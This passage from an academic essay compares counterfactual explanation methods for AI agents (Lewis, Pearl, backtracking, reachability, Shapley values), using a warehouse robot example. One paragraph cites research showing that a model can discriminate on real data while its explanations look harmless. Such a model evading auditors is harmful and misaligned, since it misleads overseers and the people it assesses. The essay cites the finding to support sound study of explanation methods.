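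Another difference is that Lewis starts with a supposition about the situation and works out what would have followed, whereas the search starts with the other action and looks for a situation that produces it. In Lewis's closest world where the robot kept working, a small late miracle in its circuits would be enough to change its action. The battery would still be at 15 and the lamp on, but the robot would fail to follow its policy, so that world would not explain its choice. The search avoids this result because it never allows the policy to fail, although it does allow the lamp's wiring to fail. We can therefore use Lewis's theory to judge whether "if the lamp had been off, the robot would have kept working" is true, but the theory does not support choosing that sentence on the grounds that its state is the nearest.

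Wachter and colleagues claim less than the phrase "closest possible world" suggests. They describe their method as nearer to the "mini-surgeries" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl than to Lewis's "miracles", and they don't say which distance would be right for establishing causes. They also have good reasons for ignoring the links between variables. An accurate causal model is difficult to build, and people checking their records for mistakes may not need one, because an error in one entry leaves the others unchanged. Similarly, if an engineer suspects that one of the robot's sensors gave a wrong reading, a state that changes only that reading describes the suspected fault.

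Feature distance is also much easier to compute than similarity between worlds, but finding the nearest counterfactual can still be hard. Amgoud and Cooper prove that it is NP-hard even when the model is a known logical formula with yes-or-no inputs, so no known method is fast in every case. Searches on large networks usually return a nearby state that may not be the nearest. On image classifiers, minimising distance tends to produce images altered only by adversarial noise.

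Lewis lets the relevant kind of similarity vary with context, so a defender could argue that feature distance is the right kind in some contexts. But Lewis also warns that some resemblances don't matter at all. The ratio of vowels to consonants, for example, has no bearing on how similar Wittgenstein's writings are to Heidegger's. An explainer therefore has to show that the variables and units suit the question. Feature distance is a fair substitute for similarity when someone wants to know which reading changed the policy's choice, but a poor one when she wants to know what would have happened in the warehouse.

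A computable measure can also include laws. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning Based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a state by a set of facts and a set of causal rules. State A is at least as close to the actual state as state B if A keeps every actual rule that B keeps and changes no fact that B leaves unchanged. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the rules.

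If we hold the robot's policy fixed and suppose that the lamp is off, there are two closest states. In one, the battery is still low but the rule linking it to the lamp no longer holds, while in the other the rule holds and the battery is not low. Neither is closer, because the method has no way to weigh breaking a rule against changing a fact. To get a single answer, the explainer must also suppose either that the rule still holds or that the battery is still low. Using a feature distance makes this choice implicitly.

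### Other properties people ask for

Researchers often want a counterfactual state to be more than close. Amgoud and Cooper review the properties that others have proposed. The robot with the double-check policy would keep working in (20, on), (15, off) and (20, off), but which of these states is preferable depends on the property.

| Property | Requirement | State for the double-check robot |
|---|---|---|
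| Minimality | Change as few variables as possible. | (20, on) and (15, off) tie |
| Similarity | Keep the distance as small as possible. | depends on the battery's unit |
| Plausibility | Use values like those in the training data. | all three if one judges each value separately; (20, off) if one judges the whole state |
| Causality | Preserve known causal relations. | (20, off) |
| Actionability | Change only what someone can change. | (20, off), for a worker with a charger |
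| Diversity | Offer several different explanations. | (20, on) together with (15, off) |

Another property is stability, which means that similar cases have similar explanations. Explaining a choice by the nearest state can violate it. If five battery points count as a distance of 1, the double-check robot's nearest state at *b* = 16 is (20, on), at distance 0.8. At *b* = 14, (20, on) is at distance 1.2, so the nearest state is (14, off), at distance 1. The robot docks in both cases for the same reason, but the explanation is about the battery in the first case and the lamp in the second.

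Amgoud and Cooper also show that distance-based methods produce only one of five basic types of counterfactual. These methods return new values that change the decision in the case at hand but may not change it in other cases. In their example, on a freezing day, a classifier recommends the cinema for a friend who likes reading. If she liked skiing, it would recommend the mountains. But on a mild day it recommends the cinema to people who like skiing too, so liking skiing does not guarantee a different recommendation.

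A "necessary reason", by contrast, is a set of features of the actual case such that changing all of them, and nothing else, alters the decision, whatever their new values are. For a robot with the lamp policy, the lit lamp is a necessary reason for docking. Amgoud and Cooper think such reasons suit people better, because one short statement covers many alternatives. However, they prove that no method can always supply one. The robot with the battery policy has none at (15, on), since it would also dock with the battery at 16. If the explainer records the battery only as "low" or "sufficient", the low battery becomes a necessary reason, although the policy is the same.

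## Deciding what else changes along with the supposed difference

If we suppose that the robot's lamp had been off, we also have to decide what the battery level would have been. Feature distance does not account for the link between the lamp and the battery, but two other rules use a causal model of that link. One breaks the law that connects the lamp to the battery, and the other keeps every law and changes the background conditions.

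*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) explains why we have to choose what else changes. In a deterministic model, the laws and the background conditions together fix everything that happens, so nothing could have been different unless the laws or the background conditions had been different.

### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl's method breaks a law by means of an intervention. To say what would have happened on a particular occasion, one takes three steps:

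1. *Abduction*: infer the background conditions from what actually happened.
2. *Action*: intervene to give the variable in question its supposed value.
3. *Prediction*: solve the altered equations under the inferred background conditions.

Suppose the evidence is *z* and we ask whether *Y* would have been *y′* had *X* been *x′*. The probability is

Σᵤ P(*u* | *z*) · 1[*Y*(*u*, do(*X* = *x′*)) = *y′*]

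The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all background conditions *u* that would have led to *y′* after the intervention.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate the steps with three equations: *x* = *u*₁, *y* = *x* + *u*₂ and *z* = *x* + *y* + *u*₃. If we observe *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and *z* = 2, the background values must be *u*₁ = 1, *u*₂ = 1 and *u*₃ = −1. If *y* had been 3, *x* would still have been 1, and *z* would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Without the first step, inferring the background values, we would not know *u*₁ or *u*₃, so *z* would remain uncertain. When an agent picks its actions partly at random, the background values include the random draw, which is why some methods for language models hold the sampling noise fixed.

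A *twin network*, introduced by Alexander Balke and Pearl in 1994, shows the calculation as a diagram. It contains two copies of the causal model, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, with shared background variables. The second copy omits the arrows into the variable that the intervention sets. The diagram shows that the two copies can differ only in that variable and in whatever it affects.

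### Keeping the laws and changing the background

A *backtracking counterfactual* leaves the equations intact and changes the background. Usually, many different changes could produce the supposed difference, so one needs a way to weigh them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a *backtracking conditional*, P_B(*u′* | *u*), which gives the probability of each counterfactual background *u′* when the actual background is *u*.

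Their procedure also has three steps. One first uses the evidence and the supposition together to update the probabilities of all pairs (*u*, *u′*). Summing over the actual background *u* then leaves a distribution over *u′* alone:

P_B(*u′* | *x′*, *z*) ∝ Σᵤ P(*u*) · P_B(*u′* | *u*) · 1[*Z*(*u*) = *z*] · 1[*X*(*u′*) = *x′*]

Finally, one predicts *Y* from the unaltered equations:

P_B(*y′* | *x′*, *z*) = Σᵤ′ P_B(*u′* | *x′*, *z*) · 1[*Y*(*u′*) = *y′*]

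In the example with three equations, *y* can be 3 only if *x* and *u*₂ add up to 3. If we raise *u*₂ to 2, then *z* is 3, as it was with the intervention. If we raise *u*₁ to 2 instead, *x* becomes 2 and *z* becomes 4. Raising both to 1.5 makes *z* 3.5. The most likely answer depends on how freely each background variable can vary under the backtracking conditional.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. One option makes the probability of *u′* fall with its distance from *u*, which here is a distance between background conditions rather than between states. Another ignores what actually happened and uses the ordinary probabilities P(*u′*). The user can also combine the two.

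### The robot under both rules

The robot's actual state was (15, on), so the charge used, *u*, was 85. If the backtracking conditional favours small changes, the rules treat "had the lamp been off" as follows.

| | Intervention | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Charge used | stays at 85 | falls to 80 |
| Lamp's equation | replaced by "off" | kept |
| Resulting state | (15, off) | (20, off) |
| Robot with the lamp policy | keeps working | keeps working |
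| Robot with the battery policy | docks | keeps working |

No backtracking conditional can distinguish the two robots. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if two models give every variable the same value under every background condition, then all their backtracking counterfactuals are the same. Both robots dock exactly when *u* is above 80, so the result applies to them. An engineer who used only backtracking counterfactuals would learn no more about which policy the robot has than by watching it for a year.

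Some suppositions also have no backtracking answer. No value of *u* makes the lamp dark while the battery is at 15, so in this model we have to break a law to ask what the robot would have done in that state.

### When the lamp can fail

Real lamps burn out, and a model that includes this possibility changes the result. Let *f* be a second background variable, equal to 1 if the bulb has failed and 0 otherwise. The lamp's equation becomes

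*l* = on if *b* < 20 and *f* = 0, and off otherwise

On the actual occasion the lamp was lit, so *f* was 0. There are now two lawful ways for it to have been off: the bulb could have failed, or the battery could have had more charge. Let *p* be the probability that the backtracking conditional gives to a failed bulb, and *q* the probability it gives to a battery level of at least 20. If the two are independent, the probability that the battery would still have been low, given that the lamp was off, is

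*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q* + *p*(1 − *q*))

A robot with the battery policy would have docked with this probability, while one with the lamp policy would have kept working in any case. With *p* at one in a thousand, the result depends almost entirely on *q*:

| Probability of a fuller battery (*q*) | Probability that the battery policy docks |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 99% |

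The first row leaves out what actually happened and is based on the assumption that the battery is at 20 or above for nine tenths of the time. In the last row, the battery's history is almost fixed. Maintenance records could provide a value for *p*, but no record shows how far the battery's history should be free to vary. The explainer has to decide that and ought to tell the user what it chose.

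Once the model includes the fault, backtracking can distinguish the two policies, because they lead to different actions when the battery is low and the bulb has failed. This agrees with a theorem in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025). Under this theorem, if one can always work out the background conditions from the observed values, one of the backtracking solutions is the same as the result of the intervention. The robot's model does not fully meet this condition, because a dark lamp doesn't reveal whether the bulb works when the battery is full. At a battery level of 15, the lamp does reveal this, which is enough here.

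Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a general version of the same device. Each equation gets an extra background variable that normally has no effect but can override the equation with a fixed value. The backtracking conditional then covers broken laws as well as changed circumstances, and interventions become a special case.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, propose a compromise that backtracks only when an intervention would produce something too unusual. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. An intervention keeps Tom on his feet despite the braking, which may be physically impossible. Their method instead lets the bus slow down gradually. It looks for new values **a′** of the variable in question and all its causes that

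minimise *D*(**a**, **a′**), subject to the supposed value and to *g*(**a′**) > *ε*

Here **a** stands for the actual values, *D* is a distance, *g* measures how natural the new values are, and *ε* is a threshold. Suppose *g* is the probability of the lamp's condition at a given battery level. With a fault rate of one in a thousand, a threshold below 0.001 allows (15, off), while a higher one excludes it and leaves (20, off) as the result. The threshold thus serves the same purpose as *p* and *q* above.

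### Where Lewis and Pearl agree

Lewis's ranking of worlds and Pearl's interventions lead to the same state for the dark lamp, because both keep the past and allow a local exception to the laws. David Galles and Pearl argued in 1998 that the two approaches agree much more generally. They counted one world as closer than another if it takes fewer local interventions to reach. They concluded that, for models without feedback, the causal framework adds no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's.

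Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, finds that this claim is right in one sense, although their argument does not establish it. Causal models without feedback correspond exactly to a subclass of Lewis's structures, so the same statements are valid in both. But that subclass obeys some principles that Lewis's structures in general do not. One of these is reversibility. If, after an intervention on *X*, also setting *W* to *w* would make *Y* equal *y*, and also setting *Y* to *y* would make *W* equal *w*, then *Y* equals *y* after the intervention on *X* alone.

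The two approaches also differ in what they can express. Lewis's theory covers suppositions such as "if the lamp had been off or the battery had been full", whereas a causal model has no obvious way to intervene on an "or". Halpern shows that in some models with feedback, one cannot interpret counterfactuals in terms of closest worlds, even if the equations always have exactly one solution. An explainer can usually avoid this problem by giving each time step its own variables, so that the robot's action now affects its battery later and nothing affects its own past.

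The agreement extends to judgements about what caused an event. The simplest test is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause, but this test fails when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause therefore allows us to hold other facts fixed, including that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that fact fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

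Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove that, in models without feedback, one can state this definition entirely in Lewis's terms, without interventions, but their version explicitly supposes that all background variables keep their actual values, which excludes backtracking. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, generalise the definition to any theory of counterfactuals, including those that permit backtracking. Roughly, *A* is a cause of *B* if both happened and there is some true statement *C* such that, if *A* had been false and *C* still true, *B* would not have happened. They also require that *A* contain nothing superfluous.

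Holding facts fixed matters for the robot as well. Setting the battery to 60 also puts out the lamp, so a robot with the lamp policy would have kept working. The low battery therefore caused that robot to dock, even though its policy ignores the battery level. To test whether the battery has any influence except through the lamp, we must also keep the lamp on, which gives (60, on). Halpern and Pass describe the same technique for a loan decision in which gender affects both salary and how reliable the applicant seems. Holding perceived reliability fixed isolates the effect of gender through salary.

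### Which reading people adopt

A user who hears "if the lamp had been off" may interpret it differently from the explainer. Pearl's firing squad example shows how much such interpretations can differ. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Suppose the first rifleman had not shot. If his rifle had jammed, the second would still have killed the prisoner. But if he had held his fire because the court had given no order, the prisoner would be alive.

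According to von Kügelgen and colleagues' review of the psychological research, people use both readings, and the question they are asked influences which one they use. Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013) found that people were more likely to backtrack when asked explicitly about the causes of the supposed event, and that most did not when asked directly about its effects. Rips and Edwards (2013) found that people try to infer how the event would most likely have come about, using the context, the exact wording and how reliably the mechanism works. Lucas and Kemp (2015) modelled such judgements with a backtracking conditional in which each background variable either keeps its actual value or takes a new one drawn from its usual distribution.

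Han, Jimenez-Leal and Sloman (2014) suggest that people backtrack if and only if doing so makes the statement true. If they are right, this is a problem for explanations of agents. A user might be told that a robot with the battery policy would have kept working if the lamp had been off. The user could accept this by imagining a fuller battery, and still believe that the lamp matters. It is safer to state what stays the same, as in "if the lamp had been off and the battery still at 15".

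### Uses in explaining AI systems

The earliest of these methods for reinforcement learning agents is the *action influence model*, which Madumal, Miller and colleagues introduced in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). It is a structural causal model in which each arrow is assigned to an action, so a variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it. People draw the arrows by hand, and the software learns the equations from the agent's experience during training.

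To explain why an agent took one action rather than another, the method follows the arrows from each action to the rewards and reports where the chains differ. In a simplified version of StarCraft II, an agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, but the model calculates that three would be best. The explanation is therefore that more depots are desirable, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

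Madumal and colleagues first tested whether their models could predict the agent's next action in six environments. The best version's accuracy ranged from 57%, for a walking robot with continuous movements, to 95%, for StarCraft II. They then showed 120 people videos of the StarCraft agent and asked them to predict what it would do next. People who had seen the causal explanations scored an average of 10.9 out of 16, compared with 9.0 for those whose explanations named only the relevant variables and 8.5 for those who had no explanations. The causal group's advantage over each of the other groups was statistically significant, but the explanations had no significant effect on trust.

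These results show that such explanations help people predict the agent. The results are weaker evidence of how the agent chooses, because the equations describe how actions affect the game, not what the policy computes. A policy might build depots for a different reason, such as a habit from training, and the explanation would still include destroyed buildings.

Methods based on backtracking have so far mostly dealt with classifiers and images. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, represent each causal equation with a neural network that can be run in reverse to recover the background values behind an image. The method then finds the nearest background values that satisfy the supposition and generates a new image from them. They tested it on photographs of celebrities and on handwritten digits, in which thicker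 strokes tend to be brighter. When the supposition is that a digit is brighter, the method also makes the digit thicker, whereas an intervention on brightness would leave its thickness unchanged.

Fatemi and colleagues combine this approach with the ordinary search for the nearest input. Their method, BRACE, chooses the input **x′** that

minimises *d*_X(**x**, **x′**) + *λ* · *d*_U(**u**, **u′**)

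among those for which the model gives the desired output. The first distance compares the inputs and the second the background conditions behind them. With *λ* = 0, the method reduces to Wachter and colleagues' search, and as *λ* grows without limit it approaches that of Kladny and colleagues.

They tried BRACE on a simple credit model estimated from German data. One applicant, a 24-year-old woman who wanted to repay $4,308 over 48 months, counted as high-risk. The methods suggested different ways for her to count as low-risk:

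| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Nearest input | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Cheapest intervention | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Nearest background | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |
| BRACE, *λ* = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |

Fatemi and colleagues prefer their own result because it raises her monthly payment by only 25%, against 46% for the first two methods. By that standard, the nearest background does better still because it lowers the payment by 15%, but it would require her to be three years older. The comparison illustrates how much the rule affects the advice, but it doesn't show which rule is best. The model was also much simpler than an agent's policy, since it was a logistic regression with a causal graph assumed in advance.

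### Matching the rule to the question

The main argument for interventions is that they isolate a cause, since any difference in the action must come from the variable that one sets or from its effects. But the resulting combination of values may be impossible. Hao and colleagues warn that a model learned from data may then predict the consequences badly, since the data contain no similar cases. For an agent, this warning applies mainly to predicting what would happen next in the warehouse. One can observe the policy's choice directly by giving it the input (15, off) and recording the action, although the action may still be an artifact.

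Backtracking keeps every state lawful and requires less causal knowledge, because it depends only on how the background conditions determine the variables. But it changes several possible causes at once. When the robot keeps working in (20, off), the reason could be the lamp or the battery. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for people who want to understand or diagnose a decision. This is good advice if they want to know what would probably have been different had the robot kept working. If understanding means knowing which input the policy uses, backtracking is the wrong rule unless the model includes faults.

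The four questions about the robot therefore need different treatment.

| Question | Suitable rule | States for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it dock on that occasion? | Intervene on one suspected cause and hold the others fixed. | (15, off) and (60, on) |
| What function does its policy compute? | Intervene on all inputs, in every combination. | all 202 |
| What will it do in use? | Keep the laws and use the ordinary probabilities of the background conditions, including faults. | the 101 ordinary states, and occasionally states such as (15, off) |
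| What could someone change? | Intervene on something the person controls and let the effects follow. | (20, off), by charging the battery |

For the last question, backtracking from a dark lamp also leads to (20, off), but it does not show the worker how to reach that state, so he might unscrew the bulb instead of charging the battery.

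## Deciding how realistic the state must be

Intervening on the lamp gives the state (15, off), which the robot never encounters while the lamp works. Whether an explanation may use such a state depends on the standard of realism. The standard could be whether the agent's own behaviour leads to the state, whether anything could lead to it, or how common it is in some body of data. A state can meet one of these standards and fail another.

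### Four grades of realism

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states into three groups by how an agent could end up in them. The paper uses the groups to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations, but they also work as grades of realism. Inputs that match no state form a fourth grade.

| Grade | Meaning | Example for the robot |
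|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The agent meets the state with more than a negligible probability when it follows its own policy. | (15, on), in an aisle on its usual route |
| Reachable but off-policy | Some other policy would lead to the state, but the agent's own policy hardly ever does. | (15, on), in an aisle it could enter but never does |
| Unreachable but well formed | No policy leads to the state, but the rules of the environment determine what would happen next. | (15, off), while the lamp works |
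| No matching state | The input does not describe any state. | a battery reading of 130% |

Witty and colleagues illustrate unreachable states with a small grid in which the agent has to move right at every step. It can never get to the upper left corner, but if someone put it there, it could still reach the goal. Random pixels on a game screen, by contrast, don't depict any position in the game, and nobody would expect the agent to respond sensibly to them.

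The grade depends on what can happen in the environment. If bulbs can burn out, (15, off) is no longer strictly unreachable. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) counts a state as reachable if some sequence of actions gives it any probability above zero, so even a very rare fault would make (15, off) reachable. Witty and colleagues require the probability to exceed a small threshold.

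### Density, and under which data

A common way to enforce realism is to add a condition to the search for the nearest state:

minimise *d*(*s*, *s′*), subject to π(*s′*) = *a′* and *p*(*s′*) ≥ *ε*

Here *p* is the density of the data at *s′*, or the probability of *s′* if the robot has a finite number of states, and *ε* is a threshold. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition of this kind to exclude adversarial examples for image classifiers, and credits it to Artelt and Hammer (2020). It measures density only among examples of the target class, so a counterfactual picture of a 9 has to resemble other 9s. Generators trained to make realistic states by imitating data are meant to meet the same condition.

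The formula leaves open which data *p* describes. Suppose the robot's battery is below 20 for a tenth of the time, and each level from 0 to 19 is equally common. While the lamp works, (15, on) then has a probability of 0.005. The probability of (15, off) varies much more:

| Data | Probability of (15, off) |
|---|---|
| A training simulator in which lamps never fail | 0 |
| A warehouse where the lamp is broken one time in a thousand | 0.000005 |
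| A warehouse where the lamp is broken half the time | 0.0025 |

In the last warehouse, (15, off) is as common as (15, on), and an explainer who used the simulator's data would still reject it.

For a reinforcement learning agent, there are at least three candidates for *p*. The training data show where training directly shaped the policy. They can cover more than the finished agent's own runs, because they include blunders by early versions that the finished agent may never repeat. The finished agent's runs show what it normally encounters. Data from use show which situations will matter to the people around the agent, and these may differ from the situations in the training data and the agent's runs. An outside evaluator often has to guess at the training data because, as Witty and colleagues point out, she may have access to the environment but not to the training episodes.

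*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) adds faithfulness as a further standard. A counterfactual is *plausible* if it fits the data and *faithful* if it fits what the model has learned about its inputs. Even a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible counterfactuals can have plausible ones, so a density condition can hide that vulnerability. The paper's method therefore changes the model instead of filtering its explanations. It generates counterfactuals during training and penalises the model when these differ from real examples, which made the resulting counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible. The experiments covered only classifiers.

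### Reachability from the present state

The density condition doesn't tell the user whether the agent could get from its present state to the counterfactual one. Two states may differ in a single feature and be many actions apart, or look very different and be one action apart. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the actual state to one where the agent takes the contrast action. They score each sequence *A* on three quantities, all of which should be small:

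- *Reachability*, R, is the number of actions in *A*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- *Fidelity*, F, is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that the agent would choose each action in *A*.
- *Stochastic certainty*, S, is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes the contrast action after *A*, given that chance events may intervene.

The total score is *L* = *α*R + *β*F + *γ*S, where the weights reflect how much each quantity matters. Fidelity excludes routes that the agent wouldn't take. If an agent prefers the blue key to the red one, explaining that it would have gone to the door after collecting the red key is misleading.

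The software builds a tree of possible futures. In each of 300 rounds, it picks a promising state in the tree, tries every available action there in a simulator, and scores the results. At the end, it keeps only the states where the agent would take the contrast action and returns the one with the lowest *L*.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with a neural network that generates states directly. In one of the two test environments, the agent has to get a clear shot at a dragon on a five-by-five grid, while trees and walls may grow back in its way. All of RACCER's states in this environment were realistic, compared with 76% of the network's. The agent took the contrast action in all of RACCER's states, but in only 58% of the network's.

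However, RACCER found an answer for only about 75% of the questions in this grid and 81% in the other environment. Of the 123 failures in the dragon grid, 80 concerned an action that a trained agent would never take in that situation, such as moving left when the dragon is at the far right. A realistic counterfactual state may not exist for these questions, and telling the user so would be more informative than inventing one.

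In a user study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw the generated states. They were no better at choosing which of two agents suited a given preference (53% against 59%, not statistically significant).

Later work by Gajcin and colleagues on the bicycle network added a version that starts several steps in the past and looks for actions that would have led to a different decision. The searches took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, while the generating network took less than a millisecond but first needed many hours of training.

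For the warehouse robot, this kind of search would reach (20, off) through the charging dock whatever the robot's policy, so it suits the worker's question but not the engineer's.

### An agent in states it could not have met

The best-known early evidence about agents in unreachable states comes from Witty and colleagues' experiments with Amidar, a game in which the player covers passages. They built Intervenidar, a simulator that closely imitates the game and lets an experimenter edit its state. Their agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward from each action and take the action with the highest estimate. The agents saw only the last four frames of the screen, in greyscale.

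To produce reachable but off-policy states, the researchers used three methods. They let the agent take over partway through games played by people, let it take over from agents trained differently, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of its own game. For unreachable states, they changed the board before play began in one of five ways:

- removing between one and four of the five enemies
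- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path
- adding a line segment to the network of passages
- marking between one and four segments as already filled in
- starting the player at a random position

The last two changes did the most damage. The agent mostly stood still, and often the game ended before it had covered a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut the agent's reward roughly tenfold, although this put the agent closer to completing the level. The boards themselves were not to blame. Agents trained with filled segments earned 77% of the ordinary agent's usual reward, and agents trained with random starting positions earned 90%. (The same check is less useful for missing enemies, since the agent trained without them earned only 14%.)

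The network's estimates of future reward did not reveal these failures. In ordinary play, their errors were small and went in both directions, but in off-policy and unreachable states the estimates were always too high.

Starting each training game with 50 random actions gave an agent wider experience, and it earned almost twice as much reward in games it took over from people and in all five kinds of altered game. Longer training made agents slightly worse in unfamiliar states, while some smaller networks did better.

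Suppose a user asks why the agent moved left, and the explanation is that it would have stood still if a certain segment had been filled in. This is true of the policy, but the user would be wrong to conclude that the agent was heading for that segment. Standing still gained it nothing and was probably a by-product of training on boards that always began empty. The same state is good evidence that the agent had not learned the general rule of going wherever segments remain unfilled. The agents tested were networks from 2018 playing one game, but newer agents also did badly in the HackAtari tests of 2025.

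Weltevrede and colleagues help to explain why random starts work. In one of their environments, an agent must reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training tasks has its own background colour and starting position. Along the best routes, the colour always matches the correct move, so an agent can learn to go by colour. An agent trained mainly on those routes failed when the background had a new colour, which no action could have produced during training. Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a period of exploration and then trains the agent from wherever it ends up. Because the agent then sees each colour with many different correct moves, it cannot rely on colour to choose a move. An agent trained this way coped much better with new colours.

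So an agent's response to an unreachable state depends partly on which connections its training happened to break. If the warehouse robot had trained with lamps that sometimes failed, the lamp policy would have reduced its reward. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that acts perfectly in every reachable state could still perform very badly in an unreachable one.

### Four policies with the same record

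The argument for requiring realism is that a network's output in states that were absent from its training depends on its architecture, its random initial weights and other things that have nothing to do with the task. Two robots could go through the same training, behave identically in every ordinary state and do opposite things at (15, off). On this view, neither response explains why the robot docked yesterday, when the lamp was lit.

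The main argument against the requirement is that it can hide exactly what the questioner wants to know. The lamp, battery and double-check policies all fit the robot's logs, and so does an *either* policy, which docks if the lamp is on or the battery is below 20. Two unrealistic states distinguish all four:

| Policy | (15, on) | (20, off) | (15, off) | (20, on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | dock | keep working | keep working | dock |
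| Battery only | dock | keep working | dock | keep working |
| Either | dock | keep working | dock | dock |
| Both (double-check) | dock | keep working | keep working | keep working |

No number of realistic states could do this.

A defender of realism can reply that the differences don't matter if they never show. This is right as long as the lamp works, but people often want an explanation because they worry about what will happen when something breaks.

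Two states are enough in the table only because we assumed that the robot follows one of four simple rules. A neural network might dock at (15, off) and keep working at (14, off). With 101 states outside ordinary operation and two possible actions in each, more than 10³⁰ policies fit the logs. An engineer who tests two states and concludes that the robot acts on its battery level is assuming that its policy is simple. Testing all 202 states would make that assumption unnecessary for this robot, but an agent that sees images has far too many states to test.

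### The parallel dispute over feature attribution

Researchers have argued for years about the same issue in work on Shapley values. A method that fills in the inputs not yet revealed can preserve the link between the inputs and stay on the data manifold, or break that link and leave the manifold. If the battery is again below 20 a tenth of the time, the credit to divide at (15, on) is 0.9.

| Policy | On the manifold: lamp / battery | Off the manifold: lamp / battery |
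|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.9 / 0 |
| Battery only | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0 / 0.9 |
| Either | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Both | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.45 |

Using off-manifold states distinguishes the lamp policy from the battery policy. The individual states also distinguish "either" from "both", but averaging discards that difference.

On-manifold values are always the same for two models that agree on the data, which is why the middle column is uniform. Frye and colleagues, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard this as an advantage. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the input for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Off the manifold, the adjusted network's value for sex was zero, which suggests that its predictions were no longer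 biased by sex, but the on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

Janzing and colleagues object that on-manifold values can credit an input the model ignores, such as the lamp in the second row. Setting the inputs directly avoids this and requires no knowledge of how they influence one another in the world.

The two sides draw different lessons from formally the same situation. If a network can infer a person's sex from other inputs, removing the direct route changes little for the people it assesses, so Frye and colleagues are right to distrust the zero. The robot's lamp can fail while its battery runs down, so the direct route matters a great deal in that case. Much therefore depends on whether the connection between the inputs will hold when the system is used.

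The dispute is also about extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, criticise shuffling one input's values across cases to measure how much worse a model predicts. If the inputs include sex and pregnancy, the shuffled data contain as many pregnant men as pregnant women. They simulated data from a formula that gave five inputs equal weight, then made two of them strongly correlated with each other. In random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, shuffling then ranked the correlated pair as more important than the other three, and often as more important than an input with a larger weight. The ranking stayed correct in linear models.

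A simpler case, where only the first of two correlated inputs affects the outcome, shows why. The forest's output didn't depend on the second input where it had data, but it did in the empty regions, where many of the shuffled cases lay. So the shuffled score was wrong about the formula that produced the data, though in a sense right about the forest. The score is misleading if the user wants to know about the world or about ordinary predictions, but useful if they have to anticipate the forest's behaviour on strange inputs.

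Deliberate deception makes the problem worse. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that popular explanation methods use, so that its explanations look harmless. A model that behaves well in unrealistic states may therefore still behave badly in realistic ones.

The disagreement continues. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways of shuffling an input that preserve its connection with the others. Such measures capture only the information that an input adds to the rest, so both of the robot's inputs would score zero under any of the four policies. The battery level determines whether the lamp is on, so a restricted shuffle could never change the lamp. When the lamp is on, the shuffle could move the battery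 only between 0 and 19, where the robot docks anyway.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, want explanations to reveal differences between models that make similar predictions but work differently, without depending on behaviour off the manifold. An explanation can do both if the models disagree on at least some real cases. If they agree on all of them, as the four robots do, an explanation that doesn't depend on behaviour off the manifold can't tell them apart. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues test an explanation by checking whether the inputs it names are enough to predict the model's outputs on real data. An explanation naming only the lamp would pass for all four robots, including the one that ignores the lamp. But the test caught every attempt to disguise a discriminatory model in the way that Slack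 and colleagues describe.

Sarpong and Commey treat the two calculations as answers to different questions. In their view, the calculation that leaves the manifold suits debugging and the study of mechanisms, while the one that stays on it suits questions about what predicts the output in ordinary data.

### Choosing and reporting a grade

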